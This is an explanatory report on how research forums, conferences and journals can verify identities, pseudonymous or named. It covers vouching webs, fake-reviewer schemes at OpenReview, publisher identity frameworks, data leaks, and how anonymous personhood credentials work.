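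For a network of n honest users, the number of accepted fakes is at most on the order of log n for each relationship between a real person and a fake. In the designers' simulations with a million users, that came to about ten. The bound depends on two assumptions:

- The network is "fast-mixing", meaning that a walk of roughly log n steps could end up almost anywhere in it. Abedelaziz Mohaisen and colleagues measured real social networks in 2010 and found that many mix much more slowly.
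- The attacker has few relationships with real people, well under n/log n of them. For a forum with 300 active members, that expression comes to about 36, although the theory ignores constant factors and the real limit could be quite different.

The second assumption is less safe now than it was in 2008, when an attacker who wanted 36 researchers to regard a fake as an acquaintance had to maintain 36 correspondences by hand. An AI agent can maintain them all in parallel and remember every detail. Advogato has the same weakness, because its bound of 15 holds only if the attacker fools no more than three members. If the attacker fooled 30, the bound would be 150. A forum that limits vouches should also require a kind of contact that is hard to automate, such as meeting in person or working on an experiment together.

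### Proofs that connect accounts

Larch can also link the key to other accounts without finding anyone to vouch for it. Keybase, launched in 2014, made this easy. To prove ownership of a GitHub account, a user signed a short statement with their key and posted it there, and Keybase's software checked both the post and the signature. The same method also worked for Twitter, Reddit, Hacker News and personal websites. Zoom bought the company in 2020 to get its security engineers, and development of Keybase mostly stopped. Users who had relied on it to establish their identity were left with a service that its owner had little reason to improve.

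Keyoxide, an open-source successor, keeps the list of accounts inside the user's OpenPGP key, so no company has to store it. The user also puts the key's fingerprint in each account's profile. Both the list and the fingerprints are necessary, because an impostor can make a key that lists Larch's GitHub account but can't put that key's fingerprint in Larch's profile without breaking into the account.

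A domain name can do a similar job. On the social network Bluesky, users can take a domain they own as their handle by adding a short record to the domain's settings. An account called @larch.example would belong to whoever controlled larch.example when Bluesky last checked. Foxboron, an Arch Linux developer, has proposed that every domain have a standard address where software could look up the owner's public key, perhaps with a public log of changes. He argues that people who recommend replacing OpenPGP with SSH or minisign forget that those tools don't link keys to identities or distribute them.

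These proofs suit a pseudonym well because they show that one owner controls several accounts without revealing a legal name. Someone who hijacked Larch's LessWrong account would still have to explain why the website and the GitHub profile pointed to a different key. But each linked account also gives anyone trying to unmask Larch more text to analyze.

### The Linux Foundation's proposed replacement

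The Linux Foundation, which supports kernel development, wants to replace the PGP web of trust with something more private that takes less manual work. Its chief executive, Jim Zemlin, set the challenge in October 2024, with XZ as the example. LF Decentralized Trust, the foundation's identity group, describes a design with these main parts:

- **Identifiers:** Each developer has an identifier that stays the same when the key behind it changes. Two developers can also create a pair of identifiers that they use only with each other.
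- **Relationship credentials:** A developer vouches for another by issuing a signed credential, which the recipient keeps.
- **Membership credentials:** A community such as the kernel project certifies its members, who can then show this to other projects. If the community admits each person only once, the credential can also serve as a personhood credential.

The first part would solve Sakkinen's problem, because people who changed keys would keep their vouches. The others would let people keep their relationships out of a public graph. Affinidi, which is building much of the software, adds that vouches would expire and that the people who made them could withdraw them. None of this would reveal a patient attacker's intentions. Affinidi's chief executive, Glenn Gore, conceded that the system "just raises the cost" of an attack like the one on XZ.

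The evidence from trials is thin. In February 2026 the developers tested an app with 200 people at a one-day conference. LF Decentralized Trust counted more than 650 connections between people, but Affinidi reported 251, along with 148 relationship credentials, and neither explains the difference. The attendees were also unusually willing to try such an app, because the conference was about proving personhood.

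The two organisations also described the project's status differently. In the programme for its *LF Member Summit 2026* (2026), LF Decentralized Trust promised to explain how the credentials "are being implemented" to replace the kernel's web of trust. After the event, Affinidi wrote that the idea was still being explored. When Leemhuis, who tracks bugs for the kernel project, posted about the plan, another developer asked whether it was just the 30-year-old PGP web of trust again. Leemhuis replied that he hadn't cared enough to look into it deeply.

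Ryabitsev was more hopeful. In Foxboron's thread, he compared an established web of trust to Facebook, which is hard to leave because everyone else is there. But he expected a replacement within a couple of months, and thought the kernel could stop depending on OpenPGP by the middle of 2026.

The proposal reached the kernel's developers in Prague that October. Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026) promised in *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* to give a demonstration on 7 October to show that the system was ready for kernel.org to adopt. The maintainers were due to review it at their own summit the next day.

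No decision to adopt the replacement has become public. At the end of October, kernel.org still had instructions for developers to get their PGP keys signed, so the replacement had at least missed Ryabitsev's target. The maintainers' news that month was about AI-assisted patches. The LWN passages quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) show that they dropped the requirement to tag each one, but still want to know how a patch was made and suggested explaining this in the covering message. Slashdot's headline, *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), therefore slightly overstates what they agreed.

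As part of the proposal, Affinidi advertised that developers could import their existing Curve25519 keys directly. Ed25519 uses the same curve, so after December's announcements it would be wiser to have everyone start with a new key.

### Mitchell Hashimoto's Vouch

Vouch, which the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released in February 2026, is much simpler. Hashimoto maintains Ghostty, a popular terminal program, and AI tools had made it effortless for strangers to send him plausible but poor code. With Vouch, a project keeps a text file of usernames. People on the list can contribute, and maintainers add someone by leaving a comment on GitHub. They can also denounce a user, which puts a minus sign in front of the name and blocks them:

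```
larch
-larch_2 claimed to be larch, could not confirm
```

The file lists usernames, not legal names, so pseudonymous contributors are at no disadvantage. Each project decides what earns a vouch. Projects can read one another's lists, which creates a web of trust between projects rather than between people.

Vouch was designed to keep out low-effort contributions and guarantees nothing more. Jia Tan's early patches would have earned a vouch almost anywhere. A vouch applies to an account, so a thief or an AI agent with Larch's password inherits Larch's standing. Vouch also has nothing like Advogato's limit, so every project that imports a list imports its mistakes. These can include false denunciations, and the person denounced may not know which project to appeal to.

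### A procedure for a research forum

A forum could combine the kernel's definition of a vouch with Advogato's limit, and it wouldn't need to ask for legal names. In the version below, anyone can still post, and being vouched for only gives an account a "vouched" label and a vote in polls.

1. The moderators choose 20 established members as vouchers. Newly vouched members can't vouch for others, which prevents the runaway growth from 15 fakes to 75.
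2. Each voucher can vouch for five people a year, and each account needs two vouchers.
3. A voucher signs a narrow statement, for example: "I have discussed experiments with the holder of this key since 2023, and I believe the same person wrote the posts signed Larch." The statement includes the fingerprint and expires after a year. It doesn't cover Larch's legal name, motives or conclusions.
4. To check the key, the voucher sends a random sentence through a channel the two have used for years, and Larch returns it signed.
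5. If a vouched account turns out to be fake, the moderators recheck everyone its vouchers approved.

Publishing the vouchers' names would show who corresponds with Larch. Larch could choose people who have already argued with Larch in public comments, so their names would reveal little. Or the vouchers could send their statements to one moderator, who announces only that two people have vouched. Readers would have to trust the moderator, and a leak would still expose the relationships.

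This procedure would help with Larch_2's retraction even if Larch really had lost the key. The vouchers should start by writing to Larch at the old address, since an impostor controls only the new account. If Larch replies that they never retracted anything, the retraction is fake. If Larch has lost that address as well, the vouchers can ask the owner of the new account about things from their past conversations that nobody wrote down, because someone who had broken into Larch's email could have a model search it for answers. If both vouchers are satisfied, they sign a statement for the new key, and Larch gets the old reputation back without giving a name.

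Larch has to arrange this in advance. A pseudonymous author who has never talked privately with another member has nobody who can do it.

Newcomers bear most of the burden. The table shows the most accounts the forum could vouch for in a year, and how many of them could be fake if an attacker fooled three of the 20 people who vouch.

| Vouches per voucher | Accounts vouched for | Fakes, with three vouchers fooled |
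|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 3 |
| 5 | 50 | 7 |
| 10 | 100 | 15 |

If 200 people join in a year and each voucher can vouch for five, at least 150 will go without a label. Doubling the allowance would lower that minimum to 100, but could let in about twice as many fakes. The people left out will mostly be those who don't know a voucher, such as a self-taught researcher in Lagos who can't afford to fly to a workshop in Berkeley. arXiv's endorsement rule already puts some first-time authors in that position. The kernel project helps a little by allowing video calls and publishing a map of developers who can sign keys, but attitudes there are turning against newcomers. In the report that LPAR quotes, Torvalds said it was time to make it harder for new people to contribute.

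A forum with 50 places could reserve ten for people whom no voucher knows, and award those places for work that others can check, such as reproducing a published experiment. The reserved places shouldn't come with moderator powers, because Jia Tan, who became a maintainer of XZ Utils through useful contributions and then planted a backdoor in it, would have qualified for one.

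## Checking a named researcher through institutions and accounts

Most people an editor or conference chair has to check are easier to verify than Larch. "Dr X" has a legal name, an employer, published papers and co-authors, and the editor only needs to know whether the person sending the emails is that Dr X. STM, an international trade association of academic publishers, distinguishes in *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing* (2024) between whether an identifiable person controls the account and whether that person's claims about their work are true. If a publisher can establish only one of these, STM would prefer it to be the person's identity, because then somebody can be held responsible.

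### Fake reviewers at AI conferences

OpenReview runs peer review for more than 2,000 conferences and workshops, including most of the leading ones in AI. The largest receive tens of thousands of papers and have to match them with a similar number of reviewers within days, so many recruit through open online forms. Shah, Bok and colleagues (2025), in *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review*, report that OpenReview's staff found 94 reviewer profiles with fake identities. In many cases the scheme went like this:

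1. A dishonest researcher got an email account at a respected university, or found an accomplice who had one.
2. Many universities let account holders create aliases, which are extra addresses for the same inbox. The cheat made an alias that looked like the name of somebody else at that university.
3. The cheat signed up to review as that person, listing the person's real job and papers.
4. The conference's chairs saw that someone with those papers was qualified, and accepted the application.
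5. The cheat tried to get assigned to their own paper, for example by expressing an interest in it, and then gave it a good review.

All 94 profiles had passed an email check, in which OpenReview sends a link and the recipient clicks it. Ninety-two of the addresses belonged to reputable universities, and the other two used the domains of institutions that no longer exist. Some cheats made several profiles to improve their odds. Many conferences automatically import the previous year's reviewers, so an impostor who got in once could have received invitations for years.

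The staff found the profiles during long investigations in early 2024 and April 2025. Shah and colleagues don't explain what first made anyone suspicious. Shah told Retraction Watch that OpenReview had blocked all 94 before they did any real damage. Shah also estimated, from experience rather than a count, that about one reviewer profile in 200 could be fake. At that rate, ICLR, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, would have about 90 impostors among the 18,054 reviewers for its 2026 meeting.

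Shah and colleagues mainly want conferences to link reviewers to their earlier papers instead of just their employers. A reviewer would have to use the account or email address used to submit those papers, or log in with an ORCID iD (a free, lasting ID number for researchers) that matches them. Reviewers who had never published on the platform would need someone to vouch for them, and that person would face consequences if the reviewer turned out to be fake. They also recommend looking closely at profiles created just before a deadline and merging duplicate profiles.

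They want universities to monitor email aliases and let outsiders check who owns an email address. These measures would have exposed most of these impostors quickly, but they depend on thousands of universities changing their email systems. Conferences can start linking accounts to papers without waiting for the universities.

### Papers under stolen names

The Scientist reports that neither the submission nor the peer review of the fake study in Mohamed Shaaban's name involved his university address. The journal sent a notice there only when the article came out. An earlier message to that address would probably have prevented publication.

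Shaaban wants the journal to find out who paid the article-processing charge, the fee for publishing an open-access paper. That seems sensible, because a payment is usually easier to trace than a throwaway email account. Victims can sometimes get their names removed. In a 2023 case, three publishers, including Elsevier, removed forged author names, but only after one victim hired a lawyer.

STM asked 12 publishers which tricks they saw most often, and the top answer was fake personal email accounts. The most common and serious abuses included inventing peer reviewers and naming false co-authors. A submitter can often add a co-author by entering a name and an address, so a journal needs to contact every co-author at an address it has looked up itself.

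The publishers ranked fake university accounts set up through a corrupt or hacked administrator as the rarest trick. STM suggested requiring a confirmed institutional identity from everyone as one defence. The publishers' answers were educated guesses, and the OpenReview cases show a gap in them, because a cheat who can create an alias doesn't need the administrator's help.

### What each check proves

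| Check | What it shows | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| University email | The university gave this person an inbox | Aliases, stolen passwords, lookalike domains |
| University login | The university recognises the account | Shared passwords, and accounts for people who aren't researchers |
| ORCID record | Somebody opened an account | Anyone can open one under any name |
| Publication history | Somebody with this name did the work | An impostor can copy the list |
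| Video call | Somebody can talk convincingly as Dr X | Deepfakes, or simply a stand-in |
| Passport check | The person's legal name | Forged or stolen documents, and two people with the same name |

A university email address can be even weaker evidence of identity than the table suggests. A commenter at Retraction Watch cites a 2022 article by research-fraud investigator Nick Wise about universities that sell blocks of addresses to outsiders. A login through the university can be better evidence, because the university may tell the publisher whose account it is, even if the person uses an alias. But STM notes that many universities withhold the name for privacy reasons, so the publisher learns only that somebody from the university logged in.

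The useful part of an ORCID record is its trust markers, entries that a university, funder or publisher has confirmed. Few affiliations have one. SCImago Lab's *Institution-Asserted ORCID Affiliations as Indicators of Research Performance and Institutional Standing* (2026) found that institutions had added only 316,085 of the 12.9 million affiliations in ORCID's public data for 2024, about one in 40. Researchers had added nearly all the rest themselves. An editor therefore can't treat a missing marker as a warning sign.

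ORCID has tried to get more researchers to show their email domains by letting them display only the part of a verified address after the @ sign. When it announced this, about 2.9 million active records had a verified institutional domain, but fewer than 5% of users made their email addresses public. The new marker has the same weakness as the email check. Someone with an email alias at Dr X's university could open an ORCID account in Dr X's name, click the verification link and get a green tick beside the university's domain.

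An odd publication history can help expose an invented researcher. Lloyd (2026) writes in *Moving from Identifier to Identity for Researchers* that fraudulent identities tend to have either no history or an implausibly long one. The OpenReview impostors avoided this problem by using the histories of real people.

A video call works best when someone on it already knows Dr X. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering firm, transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the firm's finance chief and other colleagues. Later that year KnowBe4, a company that trains people to recognise scams, admitted hiring a North Korean operative who had passed four video interviews. The interviewers had checked that the applicant's face matched the photo on the application, but that photo had been doctored. An editor who has never met Dr X could similarly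 be fooled by matching a caller's face to a doctored photo on a personal website.

### STM's framework and arXiv's new rule

In March 2025, STM released a draft of its Researcher Identity Verification Framework for consultation. STM's *New digital identity framework aims to strengthen research integrity in scholarly publishing* describes an approach in which publishers assess the risk, offer several kinds of check, decide how far to trust the result and learn from what happens afterwards. Publishers can choose whether to use any of it. In *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing*, Northover calls the recommendations "ideas for discussion".

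The framework doesn't set one level of checking for everybody, but its methods go roughly from weak to strong:

- **A personal email address:** not enough by itself.
- **A university email address or login:** the normal route for people who have one.
- **ORCID with trust markers:** an alternative for those who don't, or an extra check.
- **A phone or video call:** a manual fallback.
- **A passport or driving licence:** an option for people who can't prove who they are in other ways. The Publication Plan's *Restoring trust in science* (2025) includes it among the suggested methods.

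The strength of the check should depend on what the person will be able to do. A co-author who never logs in needs less checking than a reviewer, and a reviewer less than a guest editor, who can accept papers. Heard, who worked on publishing technology at the large engineering association IEEE, advises publishers to start with reviewers and editors (*Balancing Trust and Accessibility*). ChronosHub's *Trust through verification* (2025) reports that he would also limit authors' freedom to suggest their own reviewers.

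STM's group doesn't expect to stop every determined impostor. Lloyd, a member, argues that most of the fraud comes from paper mills, businesses that mass-produce and sell fake research. These mills depend on cheap, automated accounts, so even a small extra cost for each identity could make them unprofitable. That argument doesn't cover someone willing to spend a week impersonating one particular alignment researcher.

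Publishers have been slow to act. Lloyd wrote in April 2026 that most editorial platforms still accepted a personal email address as proof of identity. He blames the industry's caution, the cost of changing complicated software and editors' many other worries. STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), published in June, still lists identity verification among the tools in development.

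arXiv has moved faster. Previously, a first-time submitter needed only an email address from a reputable institution. Since 21 January 2026, that hasn't been enough, and most newcomers need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. People who have already posted in the same section don't. arXiv's page *Math Endorsement* describes another route for mathematicians, who may get an automatic endorsement if they have an institutional address and have also claimed a paper that a co-author submitted. This is close to what Shah and colleagues recommend, because it connects the account to earlier work.

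Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, says the new rule is meant mostly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish, much of it AI-generated (Library Learning Space, 2026). An endorser should either know the author or look at the paper, so somebody posing as Dr X with a competent paper could get an endorsement from a stranger. A paper's presence on arXiv therefore doesn't prove who wrote it.

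### Checking Dr X, cheapest steps first

Suppose Dr X volunteers to review for a workshop on AI safety, writing from an address the organisers haven't seen before. They can work through these steps and stop as soon as they have enough evidence for the role:

1. **Look at the account.** The organisers check when Dr X created the profile and whether the address appears on any earlier papers. A new profile with a new address isn't proof of fraud, but it is a reason to continue.
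2. **Write to Dr X at an address found independently.** It should come from an older paper or the university's own website, never from the message under suspicion. The newest paper is a poor source, because it could be a fake that carries the forger's address. The email should ask something specific, such as "Did you sign up to review for us on Monday from this address?"
3. **Ask a known co-author.** The organisers should choose the co-author themselves and look up that address independently too. A co-author who has Dr X's phone number can settle the matter in a minute.
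4. **Ask Dr X to log in** through the university or with the account that submitted earlier papers.
5. **Hold a video call** that includes someone who has worked with Dr X.
6. **Ask for documents** only if the role is a high-stakes one, such as guest editor, or one with access to many confidential submissions.

The second step also works for a collaborator who receives an unexpected request for unpublished results. It exposed the false submission in Ariel Karlinsky's name, even though the conference organisers weren't trying to check anything.

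A large conference could automate this check. Suppose ICLR emailed all 18,054 reviewers at addresses taken from their older papers, 90 of the reviewers were impostors, and 70% of the real researchers replied. About 63 people would say they had never signed up. Around 5,400 would not reply, and nearly all of those would have genuine profiles, so the conference shouldn't reject anyone for not replying. It could reserve the co-author check for people who didn't reply and whose profiles were new. The reply rate is invented, and some old addresses will no longer work, but even if far fewer people replied, the conference would find dozens of impostors with almost no work.

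### Who gets shut out

Every check that relies on an institution is harder for people who don't have one. Shah and colleagues found that a surprising number of legitimate OpenReview users had no institutional email address, and that others strongly preferred not to use theirs. In a comment at Retraction Watch, a retired scientist who still reviews papers asked what stricter rules would mean for retired reviewers. Trust markers don't solve this problem, since they are about seven times as common at universities in the top quarter of SCImago's rankings as at those in the bottom quarter.

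arXiv's rule has already drawn a complaint of this kind. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher describes asking for an accommodation because of a disability and hearing from arXiv that "we cannot make exceptions". The researcher had proposed that newcomers without an endorser could submit papers provisionally, for arXiv to review internally. That would be fairer, but would give arXiv's moderators more of the work that the rule was supposed to save them.

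Many AI alignment researchers are independent, so organisers in the field should rely mostly on the second and third steps, which work for anyone with an established website or a co-author, even without an employer. These steps don't work for Larch, who would need someone to vouch for a key, or for an anonymous employee of an AI laboratory, who would need a way to prove they work there without giving a name.

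### What happens when the records leak

Checking identities also creates records that somebody can steal. On 27 November 2025, ICLR learned that a bug in OpenReview was revealing the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs (who oversee each paper's review). OpenReview fixed the bug within about an hour, but someone had already collected the details of more than ten thousand ICLR papers and was circulating them. ICLR puts this at 45% of the conference. It must have used a larger total than the 19,525 valid submissions it later reported, since ten thousand is 51% of those.

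By the next morning, someone had posted comments on 600 papers, naming their reviewers. Outsiders harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. The bug had existed for about three weeks, and ICLR had heard that people might have been exploiting it since 11 November. The organisers therefore froze the discussions, restored every review to its state before the discussion period and gave each paper a new area chair. They also banned the person who had spread the names.

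The leak did less damage to other conferences that used OpenReview. ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) reports that it revealed the identities of chairs on only nine of ACL Rolling Review's papers. NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* threatened penalties, including bans, for anyone who exploited or shared the leaked names. HotCRP, another system for managing peer review, also had a vulnerability, which dated from October 2025 and which Kohler (2026) disclosed in *Security notice 202601*.

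ICLR could replace its area chairs, but authors would still know who had criticised their papers. A leak of passport scans would be worse, because thieves could use them to impersonate the same researchers elsewhere. In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents through a company that handled its customer support.

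A journal that needs to check an identity document should therefore avoid keeping a copy. It can have a verification company examine the passport, delete the images and report only whether the name matched. The journal then stores the result, the date and the method. Someone who broke into its database would learn that Dr X had passed a check in March, but wouldn't get a copy of the passport.

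## Proving one is a person without giving a name

A forum often doesn't need to know its users' names, whereas a journal has to learn Dr X's name even if it deletes the passport scan. If twenty new accounts reply to Larch's retraction within an hour, the forum's moderators mainly want to know whether the accounts belong to twenty people or one. A personhood credential is meant to let them find out, by showing that its holder is a real person without showing which one.

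*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarises two older results that explain the appeal of proving one is a person without giving a name. John Douceur showed that, under realistic assumptions, nobody can prevent Sybil attacks without a central authority to vouch for identities. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied communities where new names are free. Anyone who misbehaves can come back as a newcomer, so the community has to distrust all newcomers, including honest ones. Friedman and Resnick proposed instead a free name that its owner can't replace.

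### Two requirements that pull against each other

Adler and colleagues define a personhood credential by two requirements:

- **A credential limit.** The issuer gives each person at most one credential and checks at enrolment that they don't already have one. Credentials also expire or need renewing, so that a stolen or sold one doesn't work forever.
- **Unlinkable pseudonymity.** The holder has a separate pseudonym at each site. The sites can't use the credential to connect these pseudonyms, even if they pool their records with the issuer's.

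Limiting each person to one account is easy, and so is keeping them anonymous, but doing both takes some cryptography. Requiring a passport number limits people to one account but identifies them everywhere. New key pairs don't identify anyone, but one person can make a thousand of them.

### Larch joins two forums

The usual design works like this:

1. Larch's phone picks a secret number, s, which never leaves the phone.
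2. The issuer checks that Larch is a person who hasn't enrolled before.
3. The phone computes a commitment, a value that depends on s but doesn't reveal it. The issuer adds the commitment to a public list.
4. To join site v, the phone computes PRF(s, v). PRF stands for pseudorandom function, which always gives the same output for the same inputs but looks random to anyone who doesn't know s. The output is the nullifier, a tag that is the same at each visit to one site and unlinkable between sites.
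5. The phone sends the nullifier with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing beyond that. Here the statement is that the commitment to s is on the issuer's list and that the nullifier came from the same s.

In a toy version, Larch's secret is 3, and every calculation ends by dividing by 23 and keeping the remainder. The issuer's list uses the number 2, LessWrong uses 6 and the EA Forum uses 13.

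| Where Larch uses the secret | Calculation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment on the issuer's list | 2³ = 8 | 8 |
| Nullifier at LessWrong | 6³ = 216 | 9 |
| Nullifier at the EA Forum | 13³ = 2,197 | 12 |

If Larch tries to open a second LessWrong account, the phone must again raise 6 to the power of 3, which gives the same tag, 9. LessWrong already has an account with that tag, so it can refuse the new one without knowing who Larch is. The EA Forum has only the tag 12, and linking it to the 9 would require Larch's secret. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret by trying a few possibilities, but real secrets have more than 70 digits.

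Larch could still cheat by making up a tag for the second account, so LessWrong needs proof that the tag came from a registered secret. In the toy version, the proof takes four steps:

1. Larch picks a throwaway number, 4, and sends the remainders of 2⁴ and 6⁴, which are 16 and 8.
2. LessWrong replies with a random challenge, say 2.
3. Larch multiplies the secret by the challenge, adds the throwaway number and sends the result: 3 × 2 + 4 = 10.
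4. LessWrong checks the 10 against the nullifier and the commitment. For the nullifier, 6¹⁰ and 8 × 9² both leave a remainder of 4. For the commitment, 2¹⁰ and 16 × 8² both leave 12.

Both checks pass because the same secret produced the 9 and the commitment on the list. The 10 doesn't reveal the secret, because LessWrong never sees the throwaway number. Someone without the secret could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance, which is practically impossible with numbers of realistic size.

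This simple proof is flawed because it shows LessWrong which entry on the list is Larch's. A full system proves only that the commitment is somewhere on the list. It can do this by combining the whole list into a single hash, as OpenTimestamps does with files, and proving that hashes linking the commitment to that single hash exist, without showing them. This no longer takes long. Microsoft's *Vega*, which proves facts from government-issued credentials, generates a proof in under a tenth of a second on an ordinary device.

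Larch's anonymity depends on how many people the issuer has enrolled. If the issuer has enrolled 30 people at one alignment workshop, Larch is one of those 30. Timing can narrow this further, for example if Ana Ruiz enrols at 3:00 and a new account appears at 3:02. The credential also doesn't hide an internet address or a writing style. Two forums that couldn't match the numbers 9 and 12 could still use a model to judge whether the same person wrote both sets of posts.

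### More issuers mean more accounts

One person can open up to three accounts on a forum that accepts credentials from three issuers and allows one account per credential. Larch would have a different secret with each issuer, so the three nullifiers wouldn't match. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) states the general rule for a related design, which is that a person can have at most as many identities on a site as the accepted issuers allow in total.

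Someone who wants twenty accounts on a forum needs twenty people if the forum accepts one issuer, seven if it accepts three, and four if it accepts five.

Adler and colleagues still prefer several issuers. A single issuer would shut out anyone who distrusted it or didn't qualify, and it would have a great deal of power over who can speak online. They suggest two ways to limit the duplication. A site can choose issuers whose members barely overlap, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents. Or issuers that rely on the same identity card can check with one another whether somebody has already used it, though some people will have picked one issuer to avoid another.

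Porcelli's rule holds only if every issuer is honest and no one enrols with the same issuer twice. His design uses the digital identity wallets that EU countries must offer their residents, but these wallets don't yet prevent a second enrolment. A wallet identifies its owner to the issuer by a pseudonym, and the owner can delete that pseudonym and get another.

### Four ways to check for one person

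The cryptography only conveys what the issuer found out at enrolment. Issuers have four main ways to check that an applicant is a person who hasn't enrolled before.

| Method | Why a second enrolment is hard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government document | The issuer records each document number it has used | Some people have no document, and some have two |
| Biometrics | The issuer compares each new scan with the earlier ones | The issuer handles sensitive data, and scanners make errors |
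| Simultaneous test | Nobody can take two tests at once | Everyone has to turn up, repeatedly |
| Vouching | Members vouch only for people they know | Separate groups of friends can vouch for the same person |

Government documents are the obvious choice for people who have them. Many passports have a chip with data signed by the state, which is much harder to fake than a photo of the passport. The credential issuer can record that a passport number has been used without recording which commitment went with it. But Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official identity document.

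The main argument for biometrics is that nearly everyone has a usable iris or fingerprint. But the issuer has to compare each newcomer with everybody already enrolled. Suppose a scanner wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. That error rate hardly matters with 300 people enrolled, but with a million it would wrongly turn away about 63% of genuine newcomers. Large systems therefore need an extremely accurate measurement, usually of the iris, and special hardware that outsiders have to trust.

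Simultaneous tests rely on the fact that a person can't be in two places at once. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) discusses "pseudonym parties", where people gather in person at a set time and each leaves with one credential. Idena held its tests online, which is more convenient but requires a task that people can do and machines can't, and few such tasks are left. Porcelli cites an experiment in which judges who had to tell a person from a model with a humanlike persona mistook the model for the human 73% of the time. Thiolliere (2026), a developer at the blockchain company Parity, describes a newer system, still in testing, that uses a recurring game in which people recognise one another.

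Vouching is good evidence that someone exists but weak evidence that they have enrolled only once. For example, Ana Ruiz's colleagues could honestly vouch for her, and forum members could honestly vouch for Larch, without either group knowing that the two are the same person.

For a research forum, a document check by an outside issuer is probably the best default. If Ana Ruiz posts as "Larch", the issuer would know that she has a credential but not that she is Larch, and the forum would not know her real name. People without documents would need another route, such as enrolling in person at a conference, and the forum would have to accept that some people will use both routes.

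### Proving that hidden people vouched

A personhood credential alone doesn't show whether anyone trusts its holder. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) adds to personhood credentials the relationship credentials that the Linux Foundation plans to use for vouching. A holder can then prove facts about the vouches they have received without revealing the vouches themselves.

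The paper also gives a formal definition of what such a system should achieve, which the field had lacked. It uses "ideal functionalities", in which cryptographers imagine a perfectly honest referee who knows everyone's secrets and reveals only what the rules allow. A real protocol is secure if an attacker can do no more damage than they could with the referee in charge. The paper specifies referees for resistance to Sybil attacks, for personhood and for unlinkability, and gives efficient constructions that meet those definitions.

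*Zero Knowledge Proofs for the Decentralized Trust Graph*, a set of slides by team members Garg and Montgomery, gives the example of a cryptographer who wants to prove that at least four people with valid credentials have endorsed him, without naming them. According to the slides, traditional anonymous credentials can't do this. The new proofs use SNARKs, which are short proofs that a computation of almost any kind produced the stated result. Here the computation would check four signatures and confirm that they come from four different people, each with a valid credential.

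In the research forum's vouching procedure, either the vouchers' names were public, which showed who corresponds with Larch, or one moderator kept them secret. With the new proofs, Larch could show every reader that two of the forum's 20 vouchers had vouched for the account, without any moderator having to know which two. The personhood credentials would prevent one voucher with two keys from counting twice.

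If an account turned out to be fake, the moderators were supposed to recheck everyone its vouchers had approved. They can't do that if the vouchers are hidden, unless the forum builds in some way of tracing them, and that could leak the vouchers' identities.

The slides' other example is the Linux kernel. A developer would prove that two chains of at most five vouches connect them to Linus Torvalds, without revealing who is in the chains, because an attacker could use the names to choose whom to deceive. For now, the example omits the requirement that the two chains have nobody in common. If both run through the same careless signer, the second adds very little assurance.

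### Rented people and obedient agents

People can hand over their credentials even when the issuer is honest and the cryptography is flawless. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and pass them to AI systems, if sites don't limit how many accounts each credential can open. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*, found that this kind of trade appeared quickly in Idena, mostly run by "puppeteers" who at best paid the real people.

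Renting someone else's account may be cheap. Porcelli cites a study of a marketplace where AI agents hire people for small jobs, including credential fraud and getting past authentication, at a median price of $25. If renting an account cost that much, twenty would cost $500, which is not much of an obstacle for someone trying to sway a small forum. A campaign that wanted a million accounts on X would need $25 million and a huge number of accomplices, any of whom could expose it.

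Bans make renting out a credential less attractive. If LessWrong bans the account with tag 9, whoever rented out that credential can't use it to come back, so people who care about posting there would want more than $25 to rent theirs out. Porcelli also mentions a proposed design in which the buyer of a credential can steal the seller's secret. That would make selling riskier, but nobody has added it to a working system.

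Theft is worse for the credential's owner than renting. Someone who copies s from Larch's phone can compute Larch's nullifier for any site, then try to register there to see whether Larch already has an account. Repeating this would give them a list of the sites Larch uses. They could also post as Larch on any site that accepts the credential as a login.

Even an honest credential holder may let an AI system post for them. Adler and colleagues propose this as a use for the credentials, because it would show that an agent acts for a real person whom the site can suspend if the agent misbehaves. Porcelli's design also allows it, within each person's quota. A "verified person" label therefore doesn't show that a person wrote the post, or even read it. If forum members assume it does, the label may do more harm than good.

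### Lost secrets, dishonest issuers and broken mathematics

If Larch loses the phone and has no backup of s, the issuer can enrol Larch again with a new secret. But the new secret gives a new nullifier at every site, so Larch appears on LessWrong as a new person. Worse, someone banned from the forum could pretend to have lost a phone and return with a clean record.

The issuer can prevent this by cancelling the old credential, but only if it has stored a link between Larch's legal name and the matching commitment on the list. Adler and colleagues describe ways around the problem, including backup codes and short expiry dates, and accept that an issuer might choose an imperfect recovery process to protect privacy. Cancelling the old credential also doesn't give Larch the old tag back.

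Vozda, Peresini and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Uniqueness*, instead derive the nullifier from an identifier that the issuer has certified, with the help of several servers that each hold part of a key. Somebody who enrolled again with the same identifier would get the same tags, so a lost phone would no longer erase a reputation. The scheme guarantees one set of tags per person only if each person has only one identifier. It also creates a new risk for pseudonymous users. Identity numbers are often easy to list, so if enough servers colluded, they could presumably compute the tags of everyone in a country and look for Larch's.

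A dishonest issuer can add a thousand invented people to its list. The forum can't spot them, because the proof hides which entry each account uses. If the list is public, though, outsiders can count its entries and ask why a workshop with 60 participants produced 5,000 credentials. If the forum then stops accepting that issuer, the honest holders lose their credentials too. In the basic design, the issuer never had s, so it can't take over Larch's existing account. But it can refuse to enrol or renew someone, which is a serious power if a government is the issuer and the applicant is a dissident.

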